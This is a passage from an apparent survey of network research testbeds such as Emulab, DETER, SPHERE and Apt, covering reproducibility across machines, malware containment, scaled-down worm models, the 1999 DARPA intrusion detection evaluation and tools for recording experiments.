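Pinning an experiment to one machine makes it easier to repeat, but it can also hide the fact that the result holds only on that machine. Suppose a standard deviation of 2% separates machines of the same model, and repeated runs on any one of them have a standard deviation of 0.5%. If a researcher uses m machines and runs the test k times on each, the typical error in estimating the model's average performance is

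√(2²/m + 0.5²/(mk)) percent.

The error is about 2% with 100 runs on one machine, but about 0.65% with a single run on each of ten machines. The 100 runs would produce similar results and a very narrow confidence interval, but the interval would describe only that machine.

*TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) examined software that tries many database configurations and keeps the fastest. In each of ten runs on CloudLab, the software chose a configuration by testing on one machine, and the researchers then tried that configuration on other machines of the same model. Eight of the ten chosen configurations were unstable, meaning that the performance gap between the fastest and slowest machines exceeded 30% of the average.

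They found the cause in a similar experiment on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The database could run a query in two ways, which it estimated would take almost the same time, but one actually took about a hundred times longer. Small differences between machines were enough to change which one it chose, so a hardware difference of a few percent can cause a much larger difference in the result.

Freischuetz and colleagues tried promising settings on up to ten machines instead of one and judged them by their worst result. On CloudLab, all the winning settings were stable, and they were 7% faster on average than those chosen on one machine. Both methods ran for eight hours, but this one used ten machines. In a comparison on Azure where both methods used the same number of tests, the settings chosen on several machines were still 9.2% faster on average, so extra runs on one machine didn't replace runs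 on different machines.

Some programs are less sensitive. *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 3.69% of the mean for a data-processing application on Amazon's cloud. But a researcher can't tell by testing on one machine whether a new program will behave like this one or like the database.

Using one model of machine everywhere creates a similar risk. Ricci and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake that model's quirks for general truths, so they want testbeds to offer varied hardware as well as consistent hardware.

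Pinning an experiment to one machine is still useful for finding a bug or checking whether a small change made a program faster. To compare two systems, a researcher can get much of the same benefit by running both on each of several machines, in random order and with a reset before each run. A slow machine then slows both systems, so most of its effect cancels out. The researcher will also see if the new system is faster on nine machines but slower on the tenth.

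## Isolation from the Internet, and artificial traffic and users

Some of DETER's users wanted to run live worms and other programs written to break into computers. Emulab's software kept experiments apart well enough for ordinary research, but an escaped worm could infect the testbed's own servers, other people's experiments or the Internet. DETER's developers therefore added stronger barriers. The barriers also cut experiments off from outside servers, real users and the scale of the Internet, so researchers had to build artificial versions of these or do without them.

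### How DETER kept malicious code inside

DETER was isolated mainly because its experimental network, like Emulab's, had no connection to the outside. Benzel, Braden and colleagues (2007) explain in *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* that firewalls also blocked outgoing traffic, in case somebody plugged a cable into the wrong port.

The control network was harder to isolate because it had to carry logins and disk images. But the operators knew which machines needed to communicate over it, and how, so they could set the firewalls to block nearly everything else. They could also give their intrusion detection system, which watches for signs of an attack, strict rules without causing many false alarms. By 2010, according to *The DETER Project*, traffic normally entered or left an experiment only through SSH, an encrypted connection for remote logins.

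Malicious code could also remain in the parts of a disk that Emulab's image loader skips, so DETER could overwrite the disk with zeros before loading the next image. Overwriting the disk didn't stop researchers from accidentally downloading malicious code hidden among their results.

The staff also screened experiments before they ran. Applicants had to describe what could happen if their experiment escaped, and explain, for example, why a simulated worm couldn't infect ordinary computers. The staff sorted applications by threat and allowed for mistakes in the applicants' reasoning. For the most dangerous experiments, they could reserve the whole testbed for one team and turn off remote access.

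DETER also hired a team from Sandia Laboratories to attack the testbed. The team found several exploitable weaknesses, some specific to DETER's configuration, and the operators changed the configuration immediately. The barriers were clearly weaker than their design suggested, and one round of attacks couldn't rule out other weaknesses.

For an early test with live malicious code, the operators chose Scalper, a worm that had been circulating for several years. Most computers on the Internet already had the fix, so an escape would have done little harm. But the worm's age made it hard to run. It exploited a flaw in the Apache web server that even fairly old versions no longer had, and changes to FreeBSD had stopped it from spreading. Anyone repeating the experiment would need both the worm and disk images with sufficiently old software.

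The experiment produced recordings of realistic worm traffic for other researchers to use. However, Benzel and colleagues report that many DETER experiments didn't need the strictest containment, because the researchers had written the attack programs themselves. Some used imitation worms that could spread only between machines running special software.

### How isolation changes what malware does

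Captured malware is harder to study in a sealed network because much of it depends on outside servers. For instance, a bot is an infected computer that takes orders from an attacker's server. If it can't reach that server, it may never send the spam or launch the attack that the researcher wants to observe.

In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012) checked how researchers handled containment in 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Of the 28 papers for which containment was relevant, 20 did not mention it, six described using it, and two reported using none. Papers from the leading security conferences were only slightly better, as seven out of 11 did not mention it.

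Some of the papers that don't describe their containment may have had good containment, but readers can't tell how it affected the results. Rossow and colleagues saw spambots stop running when they redirected the bots' mail to a local server that accepted every message. They don't say how often this happened, so their observation shows only that the problem exists. A researcher who didn't know about the problem could easily have concluded that the bots sent very little spam.

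Whether a computer has its own public address can change what a program does on it. In the Waledac botnet, infected computers that shared a public address mostly sent spam, while those with their own relayed traffic for the rest of the network. Of the 30 papers for which this mattered, only three reported which arrangement they had used.

Rossow and colleagues recommend giving malware some Internet access, with limits to prevent harm. In their own tests, they let the malware use the web, chat services and the domain name system (DNS). They redirected spam and attempted infections to decoy machines and limited bandwidth and the number of connections. They typically ran each of 10,670 samples for at least an hour, but stopped after 15 minutes if the sample hadn't used the network.

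Only 4,235 of the samples, or 39.7%, showed any network activity. Missing servers can explain only some of the inactive samples, since Rossow and colleagues estimated that 3% to 33% of the collection they drew from was legitimate software. Other samples may have been inactive because they needed a user to type or click. Just one of the 36 papers explicitly used sophisticated imitation of a user to trigger malware.

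Some of the active samples were not behaving normally either, because security organisations had taken over the servers they contacted. This affected at least 59 of 394 runs of the Sality malware (15%) and 27 of 548 runs of Virut. Internet access therefore makes an experiment more realistic only while the attacker's servers are working. A second team could run the same program on the same machines a year later and see different behaviour.

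A server inside the testbed would stay the same, but researchers would have to write it. Rossow and colleagues warn that servers run by researchers may behave far more predictably than an attacker's. Researchers who want a repeatable experiment may have to accept this, but they should report this limitation, because a detection method that relies on regular communication could perform much better in the laboratory than in practice.

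### Rules for limited contact with the Internet

DETER's developers also came to see full isolation as too restrictive. In *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues (2008) argued that a testbed has to block everything only if its operators know nothing about the experiment. If the researcher can guarantee certain limits on what the experiment will do, the testbed can allow more contact with the outside.

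One example is a worm that shuts itself down unless it receives a "heartbeat" message every 30 seconds, which is a constraint on the experiment. The constraint on the testbed is that it must send the heartbeats and prevent them from leaving. Together, these constraints ensure that any escaped copy of the worm soon shuts down.

A fast worm could still infect many computers in 30 seconds, so Wroclawski and colleagues add a rule that each copy may send only one message after each heartbeat. An escaped copy receives no heartbeat, so it can't infect anything else. But a hundred copies inside the testbed could each infect an outside computer before anyone fixed the leak.

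The rule also changes the experiment. It may be harmless in a study of how the worm chooses its targets, but it would ruin a study of how fast the worm spreads. To study speed, the researcher could instead let the worm send at full speed but only to a small range of private addresses, to which Internet routers don't forward traffic. That restriction would ruin a large-scale study of how the worm chooses targets. The main benefit of the scheme is that researchers know the restrictions beforehand and can choose ones that don't affect their question.

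The scheme depends on the experiment keeping its promises. Wroclawski and colleagues list several possible reasons to trust it:

- The researcher believes that the program will behave as described. This is weak evidence, suitable only for very low risks unless the testbed also monitors the program.
- A tool generates the program with the limit built in. The team was modifying Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack software, to do this.
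- Someone checks the program's code, by hand or with automatic tools.
- Other software enforces the limit from outside, for example by restricting what the program can ask the operating system to do.

Researchers can easily add a heartbeat to a worm they wrote, but they can't promise much about a captured program that nobody fully understands, so outside enforcement is the most convincing option for it. But the enforcement may change how the program behaves, as the overly helpful mail server did with the spambots.

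In the version planned for DETER, monitoring tools would check the constraints throughout the experiment. If the experiment broke one, the response could range from an email to shutting down the experiment. If the testbed's own barriers failed, the whole testbed would stop. The 2008 paper proposed this design but didn't test it. Two years later, *The DETER Project* reported that the testbed could run "a small set of risky experiments" under controlled conditions, which suggests that the idea was useful but hard to apply widely.

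SPHERE offers a simpler choice. In December 2024, Mirkovic and colleagues described plans for three levels of access.

| Internet access for the experiment | Intended use |
|---|---|
| Web and SSH connections | Most experiments, for installing software and downloading code |
| More open access, with additional automatic monitoring | Internet-wide measurements and risky contact with malicious actors |
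| None | Experiments that are too dangerous for any outside contact |

The usual level of access, which includes the web, is much more convenient than DETERLab's, where researchers had to bring software in through SSH. But it also makes it easier for an experiment to depend on a download that later changes or disappears. Many bots can contact their servers through web access alone, so a researcher with live malware would need either full containment, which cuts the experiment off from its outside servers, or more open access, which makes it harder to repeat.

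### Shrinking the Internet

Even with more outside access, researchers couldn't release a worm on the Internet to see how it spreads. DETER had about 300 machines in 2007, while a major worm could infect tens of thousands. Researchers could study a company's network at full size by multiplexing, and one team emulated the Slammer worm on a network of 1,000 virtual nodes. Researchers had to use a scaled-down model to study the whole Internet.

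Early worm research on DETER included a model at 1/64 of the Internet's size, according to Benzel and colleagues. Weaver and colleagues (2004) describe this approach in *Preliminary Results Using Scale-Down to Explore Worm Dynamics* and test it by trying to reproduce the spread of Slammer.

A simple calculation shows why scaling down can work. Suppose a worm tries random addresses. Let s be the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N the number of vulnerable machines and A the total number of addresses. At the start of the outbreak, each infected machine finds new victims at a rate of

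r = sN / A.

A model at 1/64 scale divides both N and A by 64, so r stays the same. If infections double every 10 seconds on the full network, they do the same on the small one, without any change to the worm's speed. The share of machines infected follows the same S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the worm runs out of machines to infect.

But the curve starts higher in the model. If the real network has 64,000 vulnerable machines, the model has 1,000, so one infected machine is 64 times as large a share of the model. Growing by a factor of 64 takes six doublings, so the worm reaches any given share of the model about a minute too early.

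The researcher could correct for this by comparing the model with a real outbreak that begins on 64 machines, but the model's results would still vary more. A worm that starts on one machine may find its first victim quickly or slowly by chance, while across 64 machines these differences mostly average out. If infections double every 10 seconds on average, the time to infect a given share of machines would have a standard deviation of roughly 18 seconds in the model and 2 seconds on the full network. Weaver and colleagues found both effects, with the worm spreading too early and the results varying more. Repeating the experiment gives a better estimate of the average, but the extra variation doesn't show how unpredictable a real outbreak would be.

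Slammer also sent so much traffic that it filled some links, so the average infected machine sent less as the outbreak grew. To reproduce this, Weaver and colleagues needed to model congestion and group the vulnerable machines into clusters of different sizes. Small clusters are hard to scale down. If an organisation with 640 vulnerable machines becomes a cluster of ten, one with 30 becomes less than half a machine. The researcher has to merge small organisations or leave some out, although a worm might behave quite differently in many small networks than in a few large ones.

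Links cause a similar problem. The model has 1/64 of the machines and so 1/64 of the traffic, so a shared 10 Mbps link has to shrink to about 0.16 Mbps to fill up at the same stage of the outbreak. Packets stay the same size, however, so a 400-byte packet that needs 0.32 milliseconds to leave the original link needs about 20 milliseconds to leave the smaller one. The model can therefore reproduce congestion correctly even though its packet delays are badly wrong.

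A scaled-down network is reasonable for studying an outbreak's overall growth, especially if the researcher can compare the results with records of a real worm. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a defence would react in time, because the model is least accurate in the first minute.

### The Lincoln Laboratory evaluations

Researchers who test intrusion detection systems need attacks to find out what the system detects and ordinary traffic to count false alarms. Traffic recorded on a real network would contain private messages. It might also contain attacks that nobody had noticed, so the researchers couldn't be sure which alarms were false.

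In 1998 and 1999, Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to solve this with generated traffic. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded several intrusion detection systems and wanted to compare them. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe the second round in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. Their testbed imitated the traffic of a government site with hundreds of users and thousands of hosts. They launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against computers running UNIX and Windows NT.

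Eight research sites received the same recorded traffic, with three weeks of data to prepare their systems and two weeks for the test. Lippmann and colleagues reported fewer than ten false alarms a day. Systems that monitored network traffic were the most successful at detecting older types of network scanning and denial-of-service attack.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) called the evaluation a "monumental undertaking" but criticised its methods, some of which he thought might have biased the results. He also complained that Lincoln Laboratory had published little about how it validated the data.

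This matters most for the false alarms. Many detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm on unusual traffic. Real networks carry plenty of traffic that is unusual but harmless, such as packets from badly configured computers or rare programs. If a traffic generator uses only a few properly working programs, the detector has few chances to raise a false alarm. The low number of false alarms could therefore be due to good detectors or to unrealistically tidy traffic, and nobody could tell which without validation.

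MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation* page provides the evaluation plan, a network diagram, a host list and an attack database. These would help another team understand or rebuild the setup, but they don't show that the traffic resembled a real site's.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the generated traffic with traffic from a university department's server and found that many features varied much less in the generated data. Some of these features also distinguished the attacks from normal traffic.

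Their clearest example is a number in every packet called the time to live, which each router reduces by one. Most of the ordinary traffic in the Lincoln data had a value of 127 or 254, while 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic. Computers commonly start this number at 128 or 255, so the attack packets had probably passed through one more router than the ordinary ones. A detector could have caught these attacks by raising an alarm at 126 or 253, without recognising anything harmful. It would have raised few false alarms in the test but been useless on a real network, where harmless packets arrive with many different values.

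This is an emulation error in the traffic rather than in the links or machines, and repeating the test on the same recording would not have revealed it.

Mahoney and Chan showed that a detector could benefit from such clues, but this doesn't prove that the systems in the 1999 evaluation did. The risk was greatest for systems that learned what normal traffic looked like. A system that looked for known attack patterns would have gained nothing from the time-to-live values, though its false alarm count would have depended on how realistic the ordinary traffic was.

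They suggested adding real traffic to the generated data so that unusual values would no longer occur only in attacks. When they tried this with five detectors, the detectors caught fewer attacks but for more believable reasons, so the lower scores are better evidence of what the detectors could do.

Mixing recorded malware traffic into real traffic can also introduce new clues that help a detector tell the two apart. Rossow and colleagues advise against using such mixtures in place of a real-world test, but five of the seven papers they checked for this had mixed traffic this way. The malware may have run on a network with different speeds and delays, so a detector could learn to recognise the laboratory's timing. In Rossow and colleagues' own recordings, 34.7% of the active malware families had sent out at least one detail of the test computer, such as its network address or Windows user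 name, in readable form. A detector trained on those recordings might learn to look for that user name, and adding real traffic wouldn't prevent this because the name would still appear only in the malware's traffic.

Despite these flaws, the evaluations let eight sites compare their systems on the same attacks, with a record of when each attack happened, and let others use the data later without building a testbed. Researchers couldn't do this before. Mahoney and Chan could find the time-to-live problem only because Lincoln Laboratory had released the traffic, and the same flaw in a private test might never have been corrected.

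The defence of artificial traffic is strongest for the attacks that detectors missed. A detector that misses an attack in unusually tidy traffic will probably also struggle on a real network. Its successes are harder to interpret because it may have relied on an accidental clue in the data. Testing two detectors on the same data isn't a fair comparison if only one of them uses such a clue, because the worse detector may get the higher score.

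Lincoln Laboratory continued to develop its methods. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, presented LARIAT, a testbed intended to make intrusion detection systems easier to develop and evaluate.

### Imitating users

DETER gave its users several traffic generators so they didn't each have to write their own. *The DETER Project* describes SEER, a program for controlling experiments that included a large set of these generators along with monitoring tools. A researcher could use SEER to create ordinary web traffic, for example, and then add an attack.

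A traffic generator imitates the traffic people's computers send, but usually not the decisions behind it. This may be enough for testing whether a link becomes overloaded, but not for studying an attack that depends on someone opening an infected attachment, ignoring a warning or turning off a security program because it is too slow.

DETER's developers later worked on DASH, software agents meant to simulate human decisions. An agent could have goals and mistaken beliefs about computer security, so it could make some of the errors that people make. This is more flexible than a fixed list of clicks, but the researcher still has to find out which mistakes real people make and how often.

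If a researcher programs imitation employees to open 20% of malicious attachments, the experiment can show how far an attack then spreads and whether the defences contain it, but not whether real employees would open that many, because the researcher chose the number. If the result changes a lot when the figure is 5% or 40%, researchers need evidence from real people before they can use the experiment to predict what would happen in a company.

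The testbed also has to control what each participant knows. *The DETER Project* describes experiments in which people or programs act as attackers and defenders, each seeing only part of the network. A defender in a real company doesn't know what the attacker is planning and may not have an accurate map of the company's network. In 2010, testbeds didn't support hiding information in this way, so a defence could appear more effective than it really was because its operator knew too much.

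SPHERE's developers plan to involve real people through a portal for user studies, where participants can try a researcher's system and give feedback. This portal wasn't among the four they had developed by December 2024. Real participants would make some experiments much more realistic, but also harder to repeat. A testbed can restore a computer's disk between runs, but a person who has fallen for one fake email will probably be more suspicious of the next. Researchers would need new participants for each run, and enough of them to separate the effect of a defence from differences between people.

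## Recording what the experimenter did

Emulab could rebuild a network from a description file, and researchers could schedule every step of an experiment in the same file. Some researchers instead logged in to the machines, typed commands and changed settings by hand, and the file did not record this work. They could rebuild the same network months later but might no longer know how to repeat the experiment on it.

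Eide and colleagues knew the problem both as Emulab's operators and as its users. By October 2006 the Utah site had over 1,500 users, who had run more than 18,000 experiments in the previous year. Emulab gave them machines but little help with running experiments or keeping track of them. Eide and colleagues quoted the network researcher Vern Paxson, who had found that people returning to a complex study after a long break often can't reproduce even their own results. This happens, he wrote, mainly because they have forgotten the details they had in mind when they analysed the data.

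### Six faults in Emulab's idea of an experiment

To Emulab, an experiment was a single object that combined a description of a network with the machines currently assigned to it. Eide and colleagues found six faults in this:

1. Researchers couldn't run two copies of an experiment at once from the same description.
2. Emulab couldn't represent the relationship between experiments, for example that 40 of them differed only in the speed of one link.
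3. It treated everything between swapping in and swapping out as one unit, even if the researcher ran ten separate trials in that time.
4. Researchers had to organise their own data collection, and they got no help with comparing data from different experiments.
5. The description left out the programs, input files and settings that the experiment used.
6. Emulab didn't keep a history of the study, so researchers couldn't easily return to an earlier version.

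Researchers could get around some of these faults with their own scripts, as the Armada team did for its 420 file system tests. But each team then had to build and maintain its own system.

### How the workbench worked

Eide and colleagues extended Emulab with what they called an experimentation workbench, which split the old experiment into several parts. Suppose a researcher wants to test the client and server from the two-node example with different link speeds and file sizes:

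1. **Template.** The researcher submits the network description, adds `setup.sh`, `client.sh` and `server.sh` to the template's folder and commits them. Nobody can change a template afterwards. Committing an edited file creates a new template, and the workbench notes which one it came from, so the versions form a family tree.
2. **Parameters.** The researcher replaces the fixed link speed and file size with parameters, each with a default value. One template now covers all the combinations.
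3. **Instance.** The researcher picks a template and sets the link speed, and the workbench assigns the machines. Each instance gets its own copy of the template's files, so two instances can run at once without overwriting each other's files.
4. **Run.** Within an instance, the researcher marks the start and end of each trial and can choose a new file size each time.
5. **Record.** When a run ends, the workbench saves its parameter values, the logs from the program agents, any files in a special archive folder and a copy of the instance's database. Nobody can change the record later, but researchers can attach notes to it.
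6. **Replay.** The researcher clicks a button next to an old record. The workbench creates a new instance with the original files and parameter values, repeats the scheduled events and produces a new record.

Researchers could also record commands as they worked. When they typed `template_record client.sh`, the workbench saved the command as an event that it could repeat later. They could pause the recording's clock while they thought about the next step, and edit the list of events afterwards. This was easier than writing a script in advance, but they had to remember to type `template_record` every time.

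Eide and colleagues compared a record to an aircraft's flight recorder, but they were still building the tools to capture its data. In the prototype, the workbench might not save output files unless researchers put them in the archive folder.

Research is "replayable" if it comes with the facilities needed to carry it out again, either unchanged or modified. Eide (2010), in *Toward Replayable Research in Networking and Systems*, compared a packaged experiment to an audio recording, which is useful only to someone who can play it. As with a restored checkpoint, a replay doesn't guarantee the same result.

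### A month-long trial

In late 2006, Eide and colleagues asked several members of their own research group, all experienced Emulab users and developers, to use the prototype workbench for about a month. Eide and colleagues described these participants as not directly involved in designing or building the workbench, but thanked six participants by name and credited two of them, Mike Hibler and Robert Ricci, with significant contributions to its design.

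The participants used the workbench for three projects. The first was developing Flexlab, which copies conditions from the live Internet into Emulab. Flexlab's developers had been editing the network description by hand for each experiment, overwriting the previous version, and they archived their results by hand or sometimes not at all. With the workbench, they turned their settings into parameters, and their scripts started and stopped automatically with each run. They also used it to manage and review data from dozens of experiments for their paper.

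In the second project, one of these developers compared BitTorrent on Flexlab and PlanetLab. He automated everything from installing BitTorrent to drawing the graphs. But PlanetLab machines sometimes became unavailable between runs, which the workbench couldn't handle at first. He also wanted to change the network itself between runs, not just the parameters. Eide and colleagues quickly added support for both.

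In the third project, the researcher used a large imitation of a data centre with two groups of servers to test programs that send new clients to the less busy group. He found the workbench extremely useful because it saved the parameter values with each run, so he didn't have to track which settings produced which results. He could also analyse the data while a run was in progress.

The main complaint was that the workbench was slow. At the end of each run, it had to stop the programs, collect data from all the machines and store the record. The researcher couldn't safely continue until it had finished.

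| Experiment | Size of record | Space used in storage | Time to close the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost empty template | 88 KB | 48 KB | 48 seconds |
| BitTorrent | 31,782 KB | 19,380 KB | 418 seconds |
| Data centre | 72,330 KB | 20,240 KB | 861 seconds |

Storage space wasn't a problem, since a thousand of the largest records would take up only about 20 gigabytes. But the researcher had to wait more than 14 minutes after a single run of the data centre experiment. Even an almost empty record took 48 seconds to close. If the Armada team had closed one after each of its 420 tests, this would have added 5.6 hours to a 30-hour study. Eide and colleagues planned to let the next run start while the workbench was still collecting data from the last.

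Eide and colleagues had intended to keep every record forever, but participants kept asking for a way to delete records because they didn't want to look at their "junk" or let other people see their mistakes. Deleting failed runs can make a result look more reliable than it is. If a system worked in 10 of 30 runs and the researcher deletes the 20 failures, the remaining records show a perfect success rate. Eide and colleagues planned several options, from hiding a record to erasing it permanently. Hiding failed runs would reduce clutter and still leave evidence that they took place.

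The trial was big enough to reveal these problems, and researchers outside Utah would probably have run into them too. It provides much weaker evidence about the benefits, because the participants already knew Emulab well and the developers fixed bugs as participants reported them. Even so, Flexlab's developers said that early faults in the prototype sometimes made it more painful and time-consuming to use than their old system.

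The trial also provided almost no evidence about replay, the main purpose of the workbench. Flexlab's developers didn't use replay, and Eide and colleagues don't describe anyone using it in the other two projects. They also didn't ask a second team to repeat an experiment from its records.

### Whether a run starts afresh

Flexlab's developers also didn't know whether a run began with the files and database left by the previous run or started afresh. It could be a mixture. Between runs, the workbench restarted the program agents and the clock for scheduled events. Clearing the old logs and resetting the database were optional, and the procedure didn't reload the disks.

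A file left over from one run could easily change the result of the next. Suppose a client downloads a file in 60 seconds during the first run and keeps a copy on its disk. In the second run, it finds the copy and finishes in 2 seconds. A researcher who had changed a setting between the two runs might think the new setting had made the download 30 times faster.

A replay might not produce the same result either. The workbench would create a new instance without the copy left by the first run, so the download would take 60 seconds again. The record of the second run could list every command and setting correctly and still omit the reason for the original result.

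Researchers comparing two versions of a program usually need a fresh start, but someone studying how a server slows down after days of use has to keep what earlier runs left behind. In either case, the starting state is part of the experiment, so the record should include it. Eide and colleagues attributed the confusion to their model, which didn't clearly represent how long each part of an experiment should last, and they planned to refine it.

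### Whether researchers adopted the workbench

The workbench probably never became a normal part of using Emulab. When Eide returned to the subject in 2010, he gave no figures for its use and wrote that packaging research "still requires too much human effort". He also described problems the workbench hadn't solved, such as experiments that depend on live Internet traffic, commercial software that researchers can't legally share, and old hardware that wears out.

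Eide suggested that researchers state which properties of an experiment others can expect to reproduce. For example, they might promise that a download's average speed will stay within 5%, but not that packets will arrive in the same order. The testbed could then determine how much to record and whether a virtual machine would be good enough for the replay.

The design of Apt, a testbed that the Utah group presented in 2015, is stronger evidence that the workbench wasn't widely adopted. Ricci and colleagues didn't include the workbench in Apt and mentioned it only as one of several systems that could complement theirs. They knew it well, because Leigh Stoller had helped build it and Ricci and Hibler had taken part in the trial. If it had become popular with Emulab's users, they would probably have included it or explained why they hadn't.

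### Sharing the environment without the procedure

Apt was designed around profiles, which describe the machines and network for an experiment and include the disk images to load. A researcher starts with a basic profile, installs the necessary software and takes a snapshot, which becomes a new profile. After running the experiment, the researcher can publish the profile and link to it in the paper. Apt keeps every published version, so later corrections don't replace the version used for the published results.

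To use someone else's profile, people follow the link, enter a username and an email address, and usually get their own copy of the network within a few minutes. Creating a profile takes more work, and the creator should specify the type of machine, as on Emulab. Apt also lists the specific machines and switches it used for each copy.

Apt doesn't record what the researcher does with the machines. The creator writes instructions, typically on which scripts to run. Ricci and colleagues left automation to researchers because different fields need different tools, but acknowledged that this did not force anyone to automate an experiment well enough for others to repeat it easily.

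Researchers writing instructions usually leave out anything they think is unimportant. Ricci and colleagues cite a study in which the measured benefit of a common way to speed up programs depended partly on the total size of the environment variables, which are background settings such as the user's name and home folder. Few would think to record that size. They can also leave out more obvious details, such as the order of the tests.

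CloudLab, which the same group runs, also uses profiles, so thousands of researchers have started experiments with them. This is good evidence that profiles are convenient, but it doesn't show how many contain a complete procedure.

### Writing the procedure down on DETER

DETER's developers tried to make procedures repeatable by giving researchers better ways to control experiments. Their first major tool, SEER, generated traffic and attacks and automated whole experiments. Schwab, Wilson and colleagues write in *SEER* that researchers could choose settings from menus and save their choices as a script, or write their own in the programming language Perl.

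SEER required an agent program on every machine, plus one extra machine to control the others. The example by Schwab and colleagues had four machines in the test network and a fifth for control. The researcher added a few lines to the network description to install and start the agents. SEER tracked anything the researcher did through its menus or scripts, but it couldn't save a command typed directly into one of the machines as part of its own script.

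Schwab and colleagues expected "many, and perhaps most researchers" to use DETER through SEER. They gave no user numbers, though another project was already using SEER to develop standard tests for defences against denial-of-service attacks. They saw the Emulab workbench as complementary to SEER and hoped to use it for storage, version history and replay.

In 2010, *The DETER Project* described why such tools were hard to design. Many users didn't know enough about computer systems to use the testbed effectively, while a few experts needed advanced features and little guidance. A tool that led beginners through every step could get in the experts' way. Researchers tended to build new tools for each project, companies wanted standard tests, and teachers needed ways to stop students from copying each other's work. Security also changed so quickly that a tool for studying a particular attack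 could be obsolete by the time it was ready.

The staff wanted to describe a whole experiment, not just its network. The description would include the setup, the order of events, the conditions that must hold for the experiment to be valid, and the analysis. Researchers would start with a general model, such as a worm spreading between computers, and add details, such as how the worm chooses its targets, until the description was complete enough for the testbed to run. The validity conditions are particularly useful because a script can finish without an error message even if something went wrong. In a worm experiment, for example, the testbed could check that the vulnerable server was running before the attack began.

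MAGI, which replaced SEER, implemented part of this plan. In DETERLab's *Orchestrator Guide*, a researcher writes a file describing the procedure, adds a start command to the network description, creates the experiment and runs MAGI. The procedure can make one step wait for another to finish. In the two-node example, the client could wait for a signal that the server was ready, so it would not connect too soon.

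Hussain, Jaipuria and colleagues (2020) reported in *Toward Orchestration of Complex Networking Experiments* that people had used MAGI for more than seven years, both in undergraduate teaching and in studies of anonymous communication, industrial systems and contests between attackers and defenders. This evidence of use is much better than the evidence for the workbench, but it doesn't show what share of DETER's users chose MAGI. The tool's documentation is now marked as out of date, and DETERLab's *Orchestrator Quickstart* directs readers to the new platform.

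Many experiments evidently still weren't easy to repeat. Mirkovic, Bartlett and Blythe (2018), in *DEW*, wrote that testbed experiments were often improvised and manual. They blamed this mostly on the lack of a standard way to describe an experiment's behaviour. Their proposed language, DEW, separates an experiment into three parts:

- The scenario lists the actions and the order in which they happen, such as starting the server and then the attack.
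- The bindings connect each action to the script that carries it out.
- The constraints describe what the experiment needs from the testbed.

A second team could keep the scenario and replace the scripts with its own, which would help with replication as well as reproduction. DEW also comes with programs that translate existing scripts into the language and back, so researchers don't have to start again.

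Translating a script into a diagram can also reveal mistakes. USC ISI's project page for DEW, *Distributed Workflows for Cyberexperimentation*, includes an experiment with an attacker, a server and an ordinary client. When the developers diagrammed its steps, they saw that nothing required the log and the attack detector to start before the client's traffic. The original script might have worked because it happened to run the commands in a suitable order, but another team could have started the traffic first and lost the beginning of the data. The page describes the evidence from users as preliminary and invites more people to test DEW.

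### Recording manual work automatically

The DEW project also tried to record the work researchers did by hand. USC ISI's *From Testbed to DEW* describes a disk image that saves a new version of a file whenever someone edits it with one of several common text editors or redirects a command's output into it. If a program stops working, the researcher can look up what has changed since it last worked. Each project has to create a folder and run one command to set this up, and then researchers can work as usual. The paper doesn't list changes made by an installer or by the program under test among those the image saves.

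SPHERE's developers want to build this kind of recording into the testbed. In 2024, Mirkovic and colleagues described a plan to record researchers' actions while they explore an idea by hand, then use the recording to write a script for the final experiment. Researchers could switch from typing commands to running the script in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code, without losing the experiment's state. A poster, SPHERE (2025), presents the logging as a way to reduce how much researchers have to keep in mind, and SPHERE (2026) also lists it among the testbed's features.

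Turning the recording into a script still takes some judgement. Suppose a researcher starts a server, sees it crash, changes a setting and starts it again. The script can leave out the first attempt, which looks like a mistake, unless the server created a necessary file before it crashed. In that case the shorter script will fail on a fresh machine, and the researcher has to test it from a clean start to find this out.

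Automatic recording may also bring back the objections from the Emulab trial. If people didn't want colleagues to see their failed runs, they may object even more to a log of every command they type. Such a log could also contain passwords, so researchers would need to check it before sharing it.

### Extra work and evidence of use

| Tool | Extra work for the researcher | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
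| Emulab workbench | Put files in a template, mark each run, save output in the right folder and wait for the record to close | Six named participants from the developers' own group, for about a month |
| SEER | Install agents, add a control machine and use the menus or write a script | One other project named in its paper |
| MAGI | Write the procedure in a special format | More than seven years of teaching and research |
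| DEW | Describe the scenario or translate an existing script | Preliminary reports from users |
| Apt profiles | Take a snapshot, fix the hardware choices and write instructions | Wide use of profiles on CloudLab |
| SPHERE's logging | Turn the recorded actions into a script | Announced as a feature |

The extra work a tool required doesn't fully explain whether people used it. MAGI required researchers to write out the whole procedure in advance, yet it has some of the best evidence of use. It probably helped that MAGI was useful straight away, because coordinating many machines by hand is difficult even for a single run. Participants in the workbench trial also liked features that helped with their current work, such as changing parameters quickly, while Flexlab's developers ignored replay, which would have helped mainly later.

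DETER's successors seem to have drawn a similar lesson. *Cybersecurity experimentation at program scale*, based on eight years of experience with two large research programmes, recommends first that testbeds reduce the mental effort of designing and running experiments. SPHERE's logging fits this advice best because it takes almost no effort while the researcher is working. But the researcher still has to write a clean script at the end, when they already have the results and less reason to do it.

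Evidence that people used a tool doesn't show that its records were complete. A better test would be whether a second team could repeat the experiment and get the same result using only the saved record, without help from the original researchers.

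## Whether other researchers could rerun the experiments later

Even with a perfect record of an experiment, other researchers can't rerun it if they can't find the record or if no remaining system can run the experiment. Emulab's operators kept their old machines in service partly so that earlier experiments could still be run. DETERLab's operators eventually shut down their whole testbed.

### Old machines that hardly anyone requested

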